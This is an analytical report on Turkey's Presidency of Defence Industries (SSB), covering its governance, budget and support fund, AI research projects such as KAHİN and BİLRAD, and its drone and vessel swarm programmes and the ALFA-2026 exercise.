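# The Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB) and Turkish Policy on Military AI and Autonomous Systems

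## How SSB decides, what pays for its work, and what its plans say about AI

The Presidency of Defence Industries (Savunma Sanayii Başkanlığı, SSB) is the Turkish state agency that buys most major weapons for the country's armed forces and builds up the companies that make them. It is based in Ankara and answers to the President of Turkey. Some of its work now involves artificial intelligence (AI) and vehicles and weapons that operate with little human input. SSB is one of several bodies in this field. The armed forces set requirements and use the equipment, ministries run their own programmes, and some companies fund their own weapons development.

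An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A loitering munition is a small armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and coordinate their actions, so that one operator can direct many. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each attack. A loitering munition whose operator approves every strike is therefore not an autonomous weapon, though the same airframe with different software could be one.

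English texts use several names for the agency. Daily Sabah uses "Presidency of Defense Industries", Hürriyet Daily News uses "Defense Industry Agency" in *Turkish defense to focus on breakthrough tech in 2026*, and SSB calls itself the "Secretariat of Defence Industries" on its English website. The Turkish word *başkanlık* means the office of a chief or president, and in SSB's name it refers to the agency's own head, currently Haluk Görgün.

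The agency began in 1985, when Law 3238 set up an administration to develop and support the defence industry. A 1989 decree-law turned it into an undersecretariat, which is why older texts use the abbreviation SSM. In 2017 a decree issued under the state of emergency attached it to the President, and in 2018 another decree-law gave it its present name. Presidential Decree No. 7 now sets out its duties, while the fund that pays for its projects is still based on the 1985 law.

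In SSB's *2026 Yılı Performans Programı* (2026), the agency's Performance Programme for the year, Görgün says the sector has about 4,000 companies and close to 100,000 workers. SSB itself is small. In October 2025 it had 1,039 staff, 158 of them engineers by job title, and about 1,400 projects. By late November 2026 the number of projects in the sector was approaching 1,500, according to Yeni Akit's *150 milyar doları aştı! Türkiye savunmada destan yazıyor* (2026). An agency of that size cannot build much itself, so it works through contracts.

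### From a stated need to a signed contract

A purchase starts with the service that wants the equipment. The armed forces refer to the Strategic Target Plan, a military planning document, while the gendarmerie, coast guard and police refer to the Interior Ministry's list of security priorities.

The request then goes to the Defence Industry Executive Committee (SSİK), which decides whether to have Turkish industry produce the item, have SSB buy it at home or, where necessary, buy it abroad. The President of Turkey chairs the committee. The other members are a vice-president chosen by the President, the ministers of treasury and finance, the interior, national defence, and industry and technology, the Chief of the General Staff, and the head of SSB. The foreign minister is not a member. The President calls the meetings and sets the agenda, and the vice-president chairs if the President is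 absent. SSB serves as the secretariat, so it prepares the meetings of the committee whose decisions it must carry out.

Once the committee has decided, SSB draws up a purchasing programme and a financing plan, and signs a contract with a manufacturer. The contract covers the technical and financial terms, and SSB must take account of the requesting service's specifications and standards when writing it. SSB then checks the quality of the goods and whether the supplier has kept to the contract. The Defence Industry Support Fund (SSDF) pays for the purchase. A public body outside the security services can also buy through SSB in this way if it first transfers the cost to the fund.

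This division of labour affects who decides questions of autonomy. Whether an operator must confirm a target before a drone attacks is the sort of question settled in the specification, which under the decree formally comes from the forces that will use the drone. SSB can still influence it, since its staff know what industry can deliver and at what price.

Projects can also start in a second way, which probably matters more for AI. The committee can instruct SSB to have new weapons researched and prototypes built, and the decree also lists research, development and prototypes among SSB's own duties. Technology can therefore reach the prototype stage before any service has committed to buying it in quantity.

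Sayıştay (2025), the Turkish Court of Accounts, reproduces the decree's list of 13 duties in its audit of the agency. The duties are those of a buyer and an industrial planner, and none is to review whether a new weapon is lawful or to set limits on what software may decide by itself. SSB could still be given such work, because the last duty is to carry out any other task the President assigns, and another body could do the reviewing.

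SSB is also an owner. The decree allows it to lend from the fund, to found companies and to take shares in them, and the auditors list what it held in 2024:

- all of Savunma Sanayi Teknolojileri, a technology company whose fields of work include autonomous systems and robotics;
- 45% of Türk Havacılık ve Uzay Sanayii, the aircraft maker;
- 34% of STM, an engineering company that works on naval and air platforms and on command and control;
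- 20% of the chip company TÜYAR and 15% of TRtest, which tests and certifies defence products.

ASELSAN, the defence electronics company, and HAVELSAN, which makes military software, are not on the list. Of these two and STM, SSB is a customer of all three but holds shares only in STM.

### The 2026 budget and the Support Fund

SSB has two sources of funding, and counting only the one in the state budget greatly understates the total. SSB's *2026 Yılı Kurumsal Mali Durum ve Beklentiler Raporu* (2026), its mid-year financial report, puts the ceiling on the ordinary budget for 2026 at 1,546,524,000 lira. Three quarters of that amount is staff pay.

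| Item | 2026 ceiling (lira) | What SSB's units asked for (lira) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | 1,162,875,000 | 1,162,875,000 |
| Social security contributions | 136,343,000 | 136,343,000 |
| Goods and services | 98,910,000 | 553,523,000 |
| Current transfers | 23,396,000 | 74,126,000 |
| Capital spending | 125,000,000 | 273,988,030 |
| Total | 1,546,524,000 | 2,200,855,030 |

SSB says that this budget covers administrative spending and that its projects are paid for by the fund or by transfers from the institutions that want them. The capital line is for computers, software, machinery and building repairs. If SSB divided the entire budget among its roughly 1,400 projects, each would get about 1.1 million lira, too little to buy a weapon system of any size. SSB spent 890 million lira in the first half of 2026 and expects to spend 1,803.6 million over the full year, about 17% more than budgeted.

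Almost all of SSB's ordinary budget comes from the Support Fund. Law 3238 caps it at 2% of the fund's income, and SSB stays far below the cap.

The money for weapons is in the fund, which is held at the central bank, outside the general budget. SSB manages it under rules that the Executive Committee sets. Its main income is a share of four taxes: income tax, corporation tax, motor vehicle tax, and inheritance and transfer tax. The fund therefore grows with the economy and with inflation, and does not depend on a yearly vote over each purchase. According to Sayıştay, the fund took in 215.4 billion lira in 2024 and had expenses of 171.3 billion, of which 168.2 billion went on goods and services. SSB's ordinary budget spending that year was 1.0 billion lira, so the fund's expenses were about 170 times as large.

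More recent totals for the whole security sector give a sense of scale but do not show the fund separately. TurDef's *Türkiye raises its defence expenditure to 2 trillion lira* gives 2.155 trillion lira for defence and internal security in 2026, including 1.202 trillion for defence. For 2027 the government has proposed 3.454 trillion, which includes the money for the fund. Şencan (2026), in *Türkiye’nin 2027 Savunma ve Güvenlik Bütçesi 3,45 Trilyon Liraya Ulaştı*, notes that the most striking number in the proposal, a rise of 229%, applies only to the Defence Ministry's own lines for weapons and ammunition. It does not mean that SSB's resources would triple. Şencan also cautions that the government's emphasis on particular technologies does not mean it has set a separate budget for each.

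Sayıştay has audited SSB since 2006. For 2024 it examined the agency and the fund separately and judged both sets of accounts reliable in all important respects. Its auditors also found gaps in internal control. SSB had not finished identifying its institutional risks and had no strategy for managing them. The audits covered accounts and legal compliance, so they do not show whether any given AI project worked or was worth its price.

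Members of parliament see part of this. According to the record of the Turkish parliament (TBMM), its Plan and Budget Committee took up SSB's budget, final accounts and audit reports during the debate on the 2026 budget. The agenda for that sitting covered the budgets of nine institutions, including SSB, the intelligence service and the Directorate of Religious Affairs. But the fund's own budget is not part of the central government budget law, so the state's usual steps for allotting and releasing appropriations do not apply to it.

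### AI in the Strategic Plan

SSB's Strategic Plan for 2024-2028 has three aims and 14 targets. The first aim is to make the sector's growth competitive and sustainable, and its four targets cover exports, exchange with civilian industry and finance. The second is to use national means to develop the technologies and capabilities that will shape the future. The third is to strengthen the capacity of the agency and the sector, including their digital security and supply of skilled people.

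AI belongs mainly under the plan's second aim. The closest thing to an AI target is H2.3, which commits SSB to gaining capability in "breakthrough" technology fields. Under the same aim, H2.1 commits SSB to steadily developing present and future technologies, and H2.4 commits it to using as much domestic content as possible in its platform and system projects, which would cover the software in a Turkish drone. Under the other aims, H1.3 on technology with both military and civilian uses and H3.5 on attracting qualified people are also relevant.

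None of the 14 target sentences contains the words "artificial intelligence", and H2.3's inclusion of AI is clear only when it is read alongside the 12th Development Plan, the government's general plan for the same five years. In one of that plan's measures, the government promises to support research and product development, for military and civilian use, in "deep and breakthrough" technologies, and gives quantum technology, AI, autonomous systems and hypersonics as examples. SSB quotes that measure in its Performance Programme and describes its own plan as consistent with it, so H2.3 can safely be read as including AI. Read this way, H2.3 is also broad enough that SSB could make good progress on it through quantum sensors or hypersonic missiles and very little through AI.

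When SSB mentions AI in the plan's priorities, it is discussing digital transformation. It lists AI with digital twins, big data and 6G as technologies that are changing how organisations design products, manage projects and handle logistics. The most detailed passage on AI in the 2026 programme is also about office work, not weapons. SSB has introduced a chatbot, BİLGİN, which it trained on its own process documents. BİLGİN answers staff questions about procedure, translates, and summarises uploaded files, and SSB is working on a version that can act as a contracts expert.

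The 2026 programme has only two performance indicators, the sector's turnover and its exports, both in dollars. SSB targets turnover of $22.5 billion in 2026 and forecasts $26 billion for 2028. It targets exports of $8 billion in 2026 and forecasts $11 billion for 2028.

Neither indicator measures AI, and neither seems able to do so indirectly. A company's turnover rises when SSB pays it for a swarm project, whether or not the swarm flies. AI can affect exports only after a foreign buyer chooses a finished product, and even then the export total doesn't show how much the software contributed. The export target was also out of date almost as soon as SSB published it on 22 January 2026. According to C4 Defence, exports reached $10.054 billion in 2025, while the programme's estimate for that year was $7.26 billion. Parts of the document rest on data from the middle and autumn of 2025, which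 probably explains the gap. By October 2026, TRT Haber's *Savunmada 2027 hedefi* was reporting an export target of $11.5 billion for 2027, more than SSB had forecast for 2028.

SSB may track its AI projects even though its Performance Programme does not show this. According to Sayıştay, Law 5202, the defence industry security law of 2004, and the regulations under it prevent SSB from budgeting by strategic plan and performance for projects that the fund finances. The Performance Programme therefore covers the small administrative budget, and its tables show zero for money from outside the budget in every year up to 2028, although the fund spends well over a hundred billion lira a year. An AI weapons project would be missing from those tables however closely SSB supervised it. Each contract also has its own technical terms, which SSB has a duty to check. The two indicators establish only that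 outsiders cannot tell from the yearly document in which SSB accounts for its performance whether its work on AI is going well or badly.

### SSB in the national plans

The Development Plan gives SSB its clearest national mandate on AI, but only indirectly, because the measure on breakthrough technologies promises support without naming the body that must provide it. SSB treats the measure as the policy its own plan serves, which is reasonable because it appears in the Development Plan's chapter on the defence industry. The government's Medium-Term Programme for 2026-2028 lists the defence industry, AI and cybersecurity among the strategic fields in which the state will support postgraduate study abroad and further training in Turkey.

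Turkey also has plans devoted to AI. The newest is the *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), the AI Action Plan for 2026-2030. Its foreword credits four earlier documents: the National AI Strategy for 2021-2025, the action plan for 2024-2025, the report of a parliamentary research commission on AI, and a policy paper from the President's council on science, technology and innovation. None of the four comes from SSB or the Defence Ministry. The foreword presents AI as a source of prosperity and appeals to public institutions, business, universities and civil society to work towards the same goals. That appeal covers SSB only as one public institution among many, and SSB's distinctive role in AI comes from the defence side of government, through the Executive Committee and the fund.

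The 2026 Presidential Annual Programme, which turns the five-year plan into tasks for a single year, is more concrete. Daily Sabah and Hürriyet Daily News report that nine research and development projects that use AI are to continue, as are four projects under a technology roadmap that SSB drew up in 2020. The government also plans to sign a contract to design and produce quantum processors. Nine projects would be well under 1% of SSB's portfolio, but that share understates the role of AI, since a drone or air defence project can use a great deal of it without counting as an AI research project.

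## How SSB funds AI projects and trains people for them

SSB pays for AI in two ways. It buys some as software in equipment such as radars and warships, through large procurement contracts in which the software rarely has a separate price. It also runs a much smaller research programme that pays companies and universities to develop a technology before anyone has ordered a product. The research programme is easier to follow because SSB publishes its calls for proposals and its rules for applicants.

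### How a research project begins

An R&D Panel coordinated by SSB decides which projects to start. Its other members come from the Defence Ministry, the armed forces and the state research council TÜBİTAK, and include academics who work on the subjects under discussion. According to an SSB statement from İsmail Demir's time as head of the agency, carried in haber.aero's *SSB'den 9 yeni Ar-Ge projesi başlatma kararı*, the panel had met eight times since 2016, started 49 projects and chosen 20 fields for open calls. It had met 11 times by early 2026.

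The panel can start a project directly, for instance when a system that the forces own or plan to buy needs a critical component. It can also issue a wide-area call, known as a SAGA, in which SSB names a field and applicants propose the work. The aim is a technical demonstration, and the contractor does not have to deliver a finished product.

SSB sometimes surveys a field first through a focus technology network, or OTAĞ. C4 Defence reported that more than 200 people from 50 universities, 15 companies and various research centres attended the opening meeting of the graphene network in 2020. Participants were to split into working groups on electronics, coatings and energy, compare what Turkey could already do with what the security forces needed, and agree on priorities. SSB would then publish a report and turn it into a roadmap with plans for acquiring the technology. Unlike a SAGA, which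 leads to funded projects, an OTAĞ shapes the research agenda. Additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) had a network by 2020, and in 2024 SSB issued a SAGA for radio-frequency components made by that method.

SSB's *Eklemeli İmalat Yöntemi ile RF Bileşen Geliştirilmesi (EKİM) SAGA Çağrısı* (2024), in which SSB answers 27 questions from applicants to the 2024 call, is the fullest public account of how a SAGA works. Companies, universities and research bodies can apply, alone or together. Students can take part with their supervisors, and academics at foreign universities can serve as advisers. SSB expects projects between levels 2 and 6 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness and does not accept bare ideas. Level 2 is a formulated concept, level 6 is a prototype that works in a realistic setting, and level 9 is a system proven in use.

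A board of future users, outside experts and SSB specialists judges the proposals. It considers the applicant's facilities and past work, the research content, feasibility, the budget and timetable, and the priorities of the forces. SSB gives no weights for these criteria and no deadline for a decision. It planned to ask the forces for their priorities only after the proposals had come in, so applicants had to guess them. The outside experts can include people who work in the sector, which brings in practical knowledge but could also put an applicant's competitor on the board.

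Joint proposals had no advantage in 2024, but in SSB's *Fotonik Entegre Devre Teknolojileri SAGA Çağrısı* (2026), a call on circuits that use light, cooperation counted towards selection on topics where SSB expected it.

SSB sets no upper limit on a project's budget, but it wants most of the money to go on staff. Unless it makes an exception, it does not pay for facilities that already exist somewhere in Turkey. A winning team may hire people for the project, but the board judges the proposal on the staff the applicant already has. That must make it harder for start-ups to win, even though the government's Development Plan calls for more of them in defence technology. SSB also refuses to fund a project that has another funder, and in 2026 it required a signed undertaking that no one else, in Turkey or abroad, was paying for the work.

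Neither the 2024 answers nor the text of the 2026 call specifies who owns the result. SSB told applicants it would work out each project's structure, including monitoring and payment, after a proposal succeeded, so the individual contract probably determines ownership. This matters a good deal for AI because if SSB owns a detection algorithm, it can give the algorithm to a different manufacturer for the next radar. If the company owns it, SSB may have to buy it again, but the company has more reason to improve it and sell it abroad.

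The sums are small compared with weapons procurement. In January 2026 SSB signed 14 research projects worth about $44 million in total, an average of about $3 million each, involving 13 companies, five universities and five research institutions (SSB, 2026). TurDef's *ASELSAN Signs Large-Scale Contract with SSB for Air Defence* describes a single contract worth €1.65 billion ($1.93 billion), about 44 times as much as all 14 projects.

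Companies also bear some of the cost of demonstrating their technology to SSB. SSB planned ALFA-2026, an exercise for AI, quantum and autonomous systems, for October 2026. Under SSB's *ALFA-2026 Yapay Zekâ, Kuantum ve Otonom Sistemler Tatbikatı Bilgi İstek Dokümanı* (2026), participants pay for their own equipment, transport and accommodation, and SSB is not obliged to buy anything afterwards. This is a serious financial risk for a small company, though a large one can treat the expense as marketing.

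### What the AI projects do

KAHİN, the best documented of SSB's AI projects, is a policing project for the Gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural areas. Defence Turkey's *New AI-Powered Project for Gendarmerie General Command* (2023) names Data Boss A.Ş. as the main contractor and reports that the parties signed the contract at a trade fair that year. The project was meant to predict where and when particular crimes would happen, and its subjects included theft, drugs, traffic violations, migration and terrorism.

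SSB's current description, *AI-Supported Preventive Law Enforcement System (KAHIN) Project*, is narrower. It lists three AI modules that forecast traffic accidents, theft and drug crime from records of past events. In a fourth module, staff can define a scenario by hand for any type of crime, and the system checks it at intervals and raises alerts. Migration and terrorism no longer have their own modules, though staff could presumably enter them in the fourth. SSB still writes about the system's support for operations in the future tense, and neither SSB nor Defence Turkey gives a price.

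The three forecasts are unlikely to be equally reliable. People report serious road accidents, so those records should be fairly complete, but gendarmes find drug offences largely where they look. A model trained on drug records can therefore send patrols back to the same places, where they will find more offences and seem to confirm the forecast. SSB does not explain how it will check for this, and it gives no accuracy figures.

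SSB's *AI-Supported Situational Awareness System For Disaster and Emergency Response (HIZIR-NET) Project* describes software that examines drone and satellite images of an earthquake zone and sorts buildings by how badly they are damaged. The software also marks which roads are blocked or open, and counts people, ambulances, tents and construction machines. Emergency managers use the results to decide where to send help. SSB does not name a contractor or give a funding amount or completion date.

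BİLRAD and BERAY are closer to combat. BİLRAD concerns AI-based detection for cognitive radar. A conventional radar typically reports a target when an echo rises far enough above the surrounding noise. A cognitive radar adapts to what it has already received, which should help it detect faint targets and targets in heavy clutter. BERAY concerns receivers that pick up signals from other radars. Near a front line or a busy coast, pulses from many radars arrive at once, mixed with interference, and software must clean up the signal and sort the pulses by source before anyone can identify a radar. A weapon or its operator may later act on the output of such software, though neither project covers the decision to fire.

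BİLRAD and BERAY belong to a group of 23 research projects that SSB contracted at about the same time. SSB's English website lists HIZIR-NET and KAHİN but not these two, and no contractor, contract value or stage is public for either. The same group includes MORS, a modular navigation system. METU OGAM's *New Project*, a notice from a research centre at Middle East Technical University, shows that MORS had started by February 2025, that ASELSAN coordinates it and that it will last 36 months. If BİLRAD and BERAY are on a similar schedule, they would end around early 2028.

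SSB has funded AI for network security for longer. Herschelman's *Turkey signs R&D projects to boost domestic production of critical technologies* reports six contracts from Demir's time, including one for AI that finds and blocks weaknesses in software-defined networks. A newer project, SİBER İKİZ, detects attacks using AI and a "digital twin", a working software copy of a network. It is also meant to withstand attempts to fool the AI with manipulated data. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University's *A New Defense-industry–oriented R&D Project Accepted* (2026) lists BTS Corporate Information Technologies as the contractor and two universities as the main subcontractors, with the project running from April 2025 to April 2027. BTS and Data Boss show that smaller firms can lead SSB's AI projects instead of working under one of the big companies.

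### ASELSAN, HAVELSAN and STM

ASELSAN is majority-owned by the Turkish Armed Forces Foundation, which was set up to support the armed forces, and its remaining shares trade on the Istanbul stock exchange. *Türkiye harnesses AI to power defense industry* (Sırt, 2025) describes work at ASELSAN's research centre on computer vision, language processing and decision-making, which the company builds into its electronic, communication and warfare systems. ASELSAN gets most of its SSB money through equipment contracts. The €1.65 billion air defence contract, with deliveries from 2027 to 2031, probably includes a good deal of software, but the announced total does not separate it from radars and launchers. It is equally unclear how much of the research centre's funding comes from SSB and how much from ASELSAN itself.

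The same foundation controls HAVELSAN, which also has a language model called MAIN. HAVELSAN's most visible recent AI product is ADVENT-AI, which adds AI to ADVENT, a combat management system that connects a warship's sensors and weapons. HAVELSAN presented the first phase in 2026 with ARMERKOM, the navy's research centre, according to SDArabia's *HAVELSAN unveiled ADVENT-AI at SAHA Expo*. Its partner was the navy, not SSB, so ADVENT-AI should not count as an SSB project without further evidence. SSB does buy finished systems from HAVELSAN, and in 2026 it signed a contract for the BARKAN 3 uncrewed ground vehicle. ITU AI, the AI centre at Istanbul Technical University, has also announced joint research with HAVELSAN on how groups of robots can perceive their surroundings together and coordinate.

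STM, in which SSB has a 34% stake, makes the Kargu loitering munition. Sırt reports that the company is also studying how defence organisations could use generative AI. In one of the 14 contracts of January 2026, SSB commissioned a platform from STM for developing quantum technologies. SSB's stake may help keep scarce skills in the country, but it also gives the agency a financial interest in STM's success when the company competes with other firms for SSB funding.

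SSB's Performance Programme for 2026 also lists MAIN among the AI projects it is still developing for its own office systems, along with DAYI and the chatbot BİLGİN. SSB does not describe MAIN or DAYI, or mention HAVELSAN, but the shared name suggests that it is adapting the company's model. Besides the contracts expert, SSB is developing a personal expert and a tool for briefing notes for BİLGİN. The contracts expert could matter most, since an error in a technical clause could do far more harm than a poor summary. SSB keeps data on separate networks according to how secret it is, and it prefers domestic software where available. Both practices make a Turkish model that can run inside SSB's own building a better fit than a foreign service on the internet.

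### SAYZEK and the supply of skilled people

In its annual report for 2023, SSB set a goal of more than 150,000 workers in the defence sector by the end of 2028. The sector now employs close to 100,000, so its workforce would have to grow by about half in three years, and people with AI skills can choose from many other employers.

SAYZEK, the Defence Industry Artificial Intelligence Talent Cluster, is SSB's main AI initiative. According to Sırt, it aims to map who in the sector can do what, start joint work in important areas, bring civilian inventions into defence, and help organisations share laboratories and computing equipment. SAYZEK is thus partly a training scheme and partly a way to keep companies from duplicating each other's work.

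Since 2024 SAYZEK has run a thesis programme with the Council of Higher Education, the body that oversees Turkish universities. Graduate students get a subject that someone in defence wants studied, and the sector gets research and a chance to meet possible recruits. Haliç University (2024) published a list of proposed topics, and several are quite practical:

- On warships, AI would help the crew respond to a fire alarm by cutting the air flow and sealing the ship more quickly.
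- Another thesis would find short and safe routes for military units and defence systems from their current positions to a destination.
- In maintenance, software would warn of faults and suggest which parts to order, and would keep a record of the reasons for each message so that people could check them.

None of these topics would have software choose a target. Route-finding is the closest to autonomous weapons because driverless vehicles need it, but it also has civilian uses, such as routing ambulances.

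SAYZEK also includes an AI School and an AI summit. It is hard to judge how much any of this adds to the supply of specialists. The Performance Programme for 2026 lists SSB's training in some detail, from courses for secondary school pupils to 19 "schools" for its own defence industry experts, but it does not mention SAYZEK or give participant numbers for any programme. Judging the effect would require knowing how many people finish a course or thesis and still work in the sector a few years later, which attendance figures alone would not show.

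SSB displayed this work in July 2025 at IDEF, the defence fair in Istanbul, under the title "AI for Defense" and the motto "futureAIready". Live demonstrations included a system designed for civilian shipping that processes data in real time to give crews a better picture of their ship's surroundings. HAVELSAN showed command systems, decision aids and software for teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Sırt calls "AI for Defense" a national strategy, but he describes an exhibition and reports none of the goals, budget or responsibilities that a strategy would normally set.

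### Whether the spending brings independence

Officials justify much of this spending by saying that it frees Turkey from foreign suppliers. According to Herschelman, Demir held that full independence requires "a fully local and national capability in critical and strategic areas". In *A Critical Threshold is Crossed in Turkey's Defense and Communication Technologies*, the state research centre TÜBİTAK MAM went further, announcing that joint projects with SSB had reached stages that "will end Turkey's foreign dependence" in defence, protection against chemical and nuclear threats, and new communication technologies. The announcement marked a signing ceremony, where one of the agreements was for a device to detect chemical agents from a distance. If that project succeeds, Turkey will no longer need to import the device, but it will still be far from independent in defence as a whole.

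SSB's choice of research topics is better evidence of where the dependence lies. SSB evidently knows that a Turkish company can design a whole system and still need foreign parts for it. haber.aero reports that the panel's members approved work at their eighth meeting on low-noise oscillators and tunable filters for radar and electronic warfare, and on Turkish production processes for two kinds of radio-frequency chip. It also describes an earlier project, CEVHER, for materials in gas turbine aircraft engines that Turkey was then buying abroad. The 2026 call covers lasers, optical components and new kinds of optical processor. The Development Plan likewise puts components first in its measure on reducing dependence.

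This matters for AI because software cannot make up for missing hardware. Even if BİLRAD's algorithms were entirely Turkish, they would work on signals that had passed through a radar's oscillators, filters and chips. If a foreign government blocked the sale of one of those parts, Turkey might be unable to build the radar. Foreign governments could also block sales of the processors on which companies train and run their models. A photonics call that includes optical processors may help eventually, but SAGA projects stop at around the prototype stage, and an average of $3 million each would not pay for a modern chip factory, which costs billions.

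Figures for domestic content cannot settle the question on their own. The Performance Programme gives no rate, although domestic content is among the Strategic Plan's targets. A rate would help, but these rates usually measure value, and a part that production cannot continue without may be cheap. If 90% of a drone's value were Turkish and the other 10% included an engine that only one foreign company makes, the drone would score well but still depend on that company's government. A list of parts with no domestic source and no second foreign supplier would be a much better test, though SSB would have good reason to keep it secret.

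The spending gives Turkey real advantages, though not independence. A country that writes its own software can change it during a war without asking anyone, keep its data at home, and sell the product without a foreign software supplier's permission. These advantages may matter more than usual for AI, because the software needs frequent changes as opponents adapt. They also cost less than making every component at home. But they depend on a continued supply of hardware, and the research programme is too small, and stops too early in development, to secure that supply by itself.

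## How SSB develops and tests swarms and autonomous vehicles

SSB has funded research on air, land and sea swarms since at least 2019. The public has seen the results mostly through demonstrations, and companies or the armed forces, rather than SSB, led several of them.

### What a swarm needs

One person cannot fly 20 drones by watching their camera feeds, so in a swarm the vehicles steer themselves and the operator gives the group a task. Each vehicle has to know roughly where the others are, or they will collide or search the same ground twice. STM ThinkTech, STM's research arm, says constant communication between the drones makes them work as a single unit. The software must also divide the task, for instance by giving each drone a strip of land to search, and divide it again when one crashes or runs low on power.

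All of this normally relies on radio and satellite navigation, and an opponent can jam both. If every vehicle communicates only with a control station, losing that station stops the whole swarm. Vehicles that relay messages for each other can route around a broken link. When satellite signals fail, a vehicle can estimate its position using its cameras and other sensors.

SSB has projects on each of these problems. KERKES, which STM began in 2019 with SSB's support, is for drones that have lost satellite navigation. The drone carries a preloaded map and uses object recognition to compare it with what it observes in flight. It should work less well over open sea, where there is little to match. STM has delivered KERKES to the Turkish military after final acceptance tests, according to Shephard Media's *KERKES gives Turkey capability to operate drones in GPS-denied environment*. KAPTAN deals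 with communicating with a swarm in enclosed spaces, the uncrewed surface vessel project with operating without a central controller, and TORAMAN with coordinating different kinds of vehicles.

### From five drones to mixed swarms

SSB opened its drone swarm competition only to micro, small and medium-sized companies. The contest announcement, *Sürü İHA Teknoloji Geliştirme ve Gösterim Projesi Yarışma Duyurusu* (2019), describes four planned phases. In the first, fixed-wing drones would find and destroy targets in the open, and in the second, rotary-wing drones would navigate indoors. In the third, swarms would stop hostile drones, and in the fourth, air and ground vehicles would work together indoors and outdoors.

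The first stage of the first phase was much more modest. Each company had six months to prepare five drones, which it would launch by hand or catapult no more than five seconds apart. The drones had to get into formation, follow a 9 km route with five waypoints and return to the start. SSB would give the companies the route two hours before the flight, and they would load it into the drones at the airfield. Formation flying was part of the task, but the success criterion covered only the waypoints and the return, so a company could perhaps have met it with five drones that each followed a copy of the route and hardly communicated.

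Later stages were to add surveillance in which drones hand tasks to each other, then finding and destroying targets at short range, and finally doing the same at long range after release from a carrier aircraft. SSB was therefore aiming from the beginning to develop swarms that attack.

SSB offered each company up to 30,000 lira (less than $6,000 at the time) for the first stage, plus a 25% bonus for success. Companies that failed could keep what SSB had paid them, and those that succeeded would get an agreement for the next stage. This is a cheap way to find out which small firms can do the work, although the firms probably had to cover much of the cost.

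SSB ran the contest as part of Teknofest, a Turkish technology festival. haber.aero reports that the contest's opening round was completed, but uses the words for "stage" and "phase" interchangeably. In SSB's plan, the first stage would end with five drones landing where they had started, and the first phase would end with a long-range attack. It is much more likely that haber.aero means the first stage.

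ROBOTİM is a separate research project on drones and ground robots that are meant to scout and navigate together. According to TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's *ROBOTIM*, the technology company Polonom leads the project with Selvi, a software and hardware firm, and the subcontractors are three universities and TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, a state research centre. Demir, then head of SSB, promised a system that would work as a swarm, without GPS and "fully autonomously" (Otonom Haber, 2020). Its tasks were reconnaissance and surveillance, so "fully autonomously" does not imply that the robots would choose targets to attack.

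At sea, SSB wanted uncrewed vessels that could keep formation and manoeuvre without central control. SSB's *Unmanned Surface Vehicle (USV) Swarm Demonstration Project* also aims to add or remove vessels and mix different types, but it names no contractor. In December 2022 Demir shared a video in which eight armed vessels pushed away a suspicious boat, which Daily Sabah's *Türkiye touts herd feature of its unmanned maritime vessels* (2022) covered. The video is good evidence that eight vessels could move together around another boat. But the scene was staged and SSB's own head released it, and the video does not show who decided that the boat was suspicious or who ordered the vessels to approach it.

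The project later moved on to two kinds of vessel, ALBATROS-S and MİR, which differ in size and equipment. A statement in haber.aero describes a successful field trial in which the vessels detected obstacles automatically, changed course to avoid them and shared tasks. They also had backup communication links. A mixed swarm is harder to coordinate than eight identical boats because the software must allow for different speeds and turning circles, and a vessel may lack the sensor a task requires.

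KAPTAN and TORAMAN belong to the same group of 23 research contracts as the radar project BİLRAD, so SSB probably also started them around early 2025. KAPTAN addresses a problem SSB had already set for the second phase of its competition. Walls and rock weaken radio signals, and a drone that turns a corner in a tunnel can lose contact with its operator. In an ad hoc network, which the vehicles form among themselves without fixed equipment, a drone at the corner can relay messages to one further inside. However, some vehicles may have to stay behind as relays, which leaves fewer for the search. SSB has published little about KAPTAN beyond its purpose.

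TORAMAN is the broadest of SSB's swarm projects. According to SSB's *Joint Swarm Capability Acquisition (Toraman) Project*, it will combine air, land and naval vehicles in one swarm, and a single control station will track each vehicle's position and condition and plan missions for all of them. This is compatible with the surface vessel project's rejection of central control, because a swarm can take its mission from one station and still keep formation by itself. If the link breaks, the vehicles could carry on with their last task. For an armed swarm, someone would have to decide whether that includes attacking. SSB's short description does not address this question or give a contractor, number of vehicles or completion date.

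### The ALFA exercise

The ALFA-2026 exercise was SSB's chance to see such vehicles together outside a laboratory. SSB published its request for information on 9 January 2026 and called the exercise the first of its kind in Turkey. It wanted to observe what companies could do under real field conditions, check whether systems from different makers worked together, and give the companies somewhere to test. It planned five scenarios:

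- Air, land and sea vehicles of different makes, including four-legged robots, work from one ground control station, which also combines the data they send back.
- Vehicles enter buildings, caves, tunnels or mines, map them without satellite navigation and send the map to an operations centre.
- A swarm of one or several kinds of vehicle carries out a military task. SSB left the task open and meant to work it out from the companies' proposals.
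- Sensors and uncrewed vehicles protect undersea cables, pipelines and offshore energy platforms.
- Drones in a swarm use laser links to share encryption keys by quantum key distribution, and then use the keys to protect their ordinary radio traffic.

SSB set aside a sixth slot for applicants' own ideas, which it wanted at least two organisations to propose together. It did not ask for live weapons in any of the descriptions, though the open swarm scenario would not rule them out.

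The quantum scenario looks the least practical of the five. Quantum key distribution lets two parties detect someone listening in while they exchange a key, and SSB hopes for an unbreakable network. But small drones would have to carry the equipment and keep lasers pointed at each other while moving. The keys would also not protect against jamming, which stops messages from arriving, so KAPTAN and the backup links on the surface vessels probably matter more in the near term.

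Companies and other organisations could apply until 10 February, and SSB chose the participants. SSB promised a site, permits and infrastructure. In the common control and undersea scenarios, SSB planned to use STANAG 4817, a NATO standard for controlling uncrewed vehicles, and to send the combined picture live to NATO centres. A NATO innovation event in Canada was due to run at the same time.

The ALFA 2026 exercise, which SSB had planned for 5 to 9 October 2026, did take place. Haberler's *Savunma Sanayii Başkanı Görgün, ALFA 2026'da konuştu* (2026) reports that Görgün spoke there on 8 October about the quality of Turkey's contribution to NATO's defence. His speech does not show which scenarios SSB ran, who took part or how the vehicles performed. The request for information barred applicants from making press statements about it without SSB's written permission, which may have kept some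 companies quiet.

The Naval Forces Command ran a separate exercise later that month, so its results do not count as results of ALFA. Anadolu Ajansı's *Milli İnsansız Deniz Sistemleri Tatbikatı-2026'nın "Seçkin Gözlemci Günü" tamamlandı* (2026) describes an observers' day held off Antalya with 18 ships, 11 aircraft and 1,300 personnel, where the navy used uncrewed systems to practise clearing mines and scouting a hostile coast.

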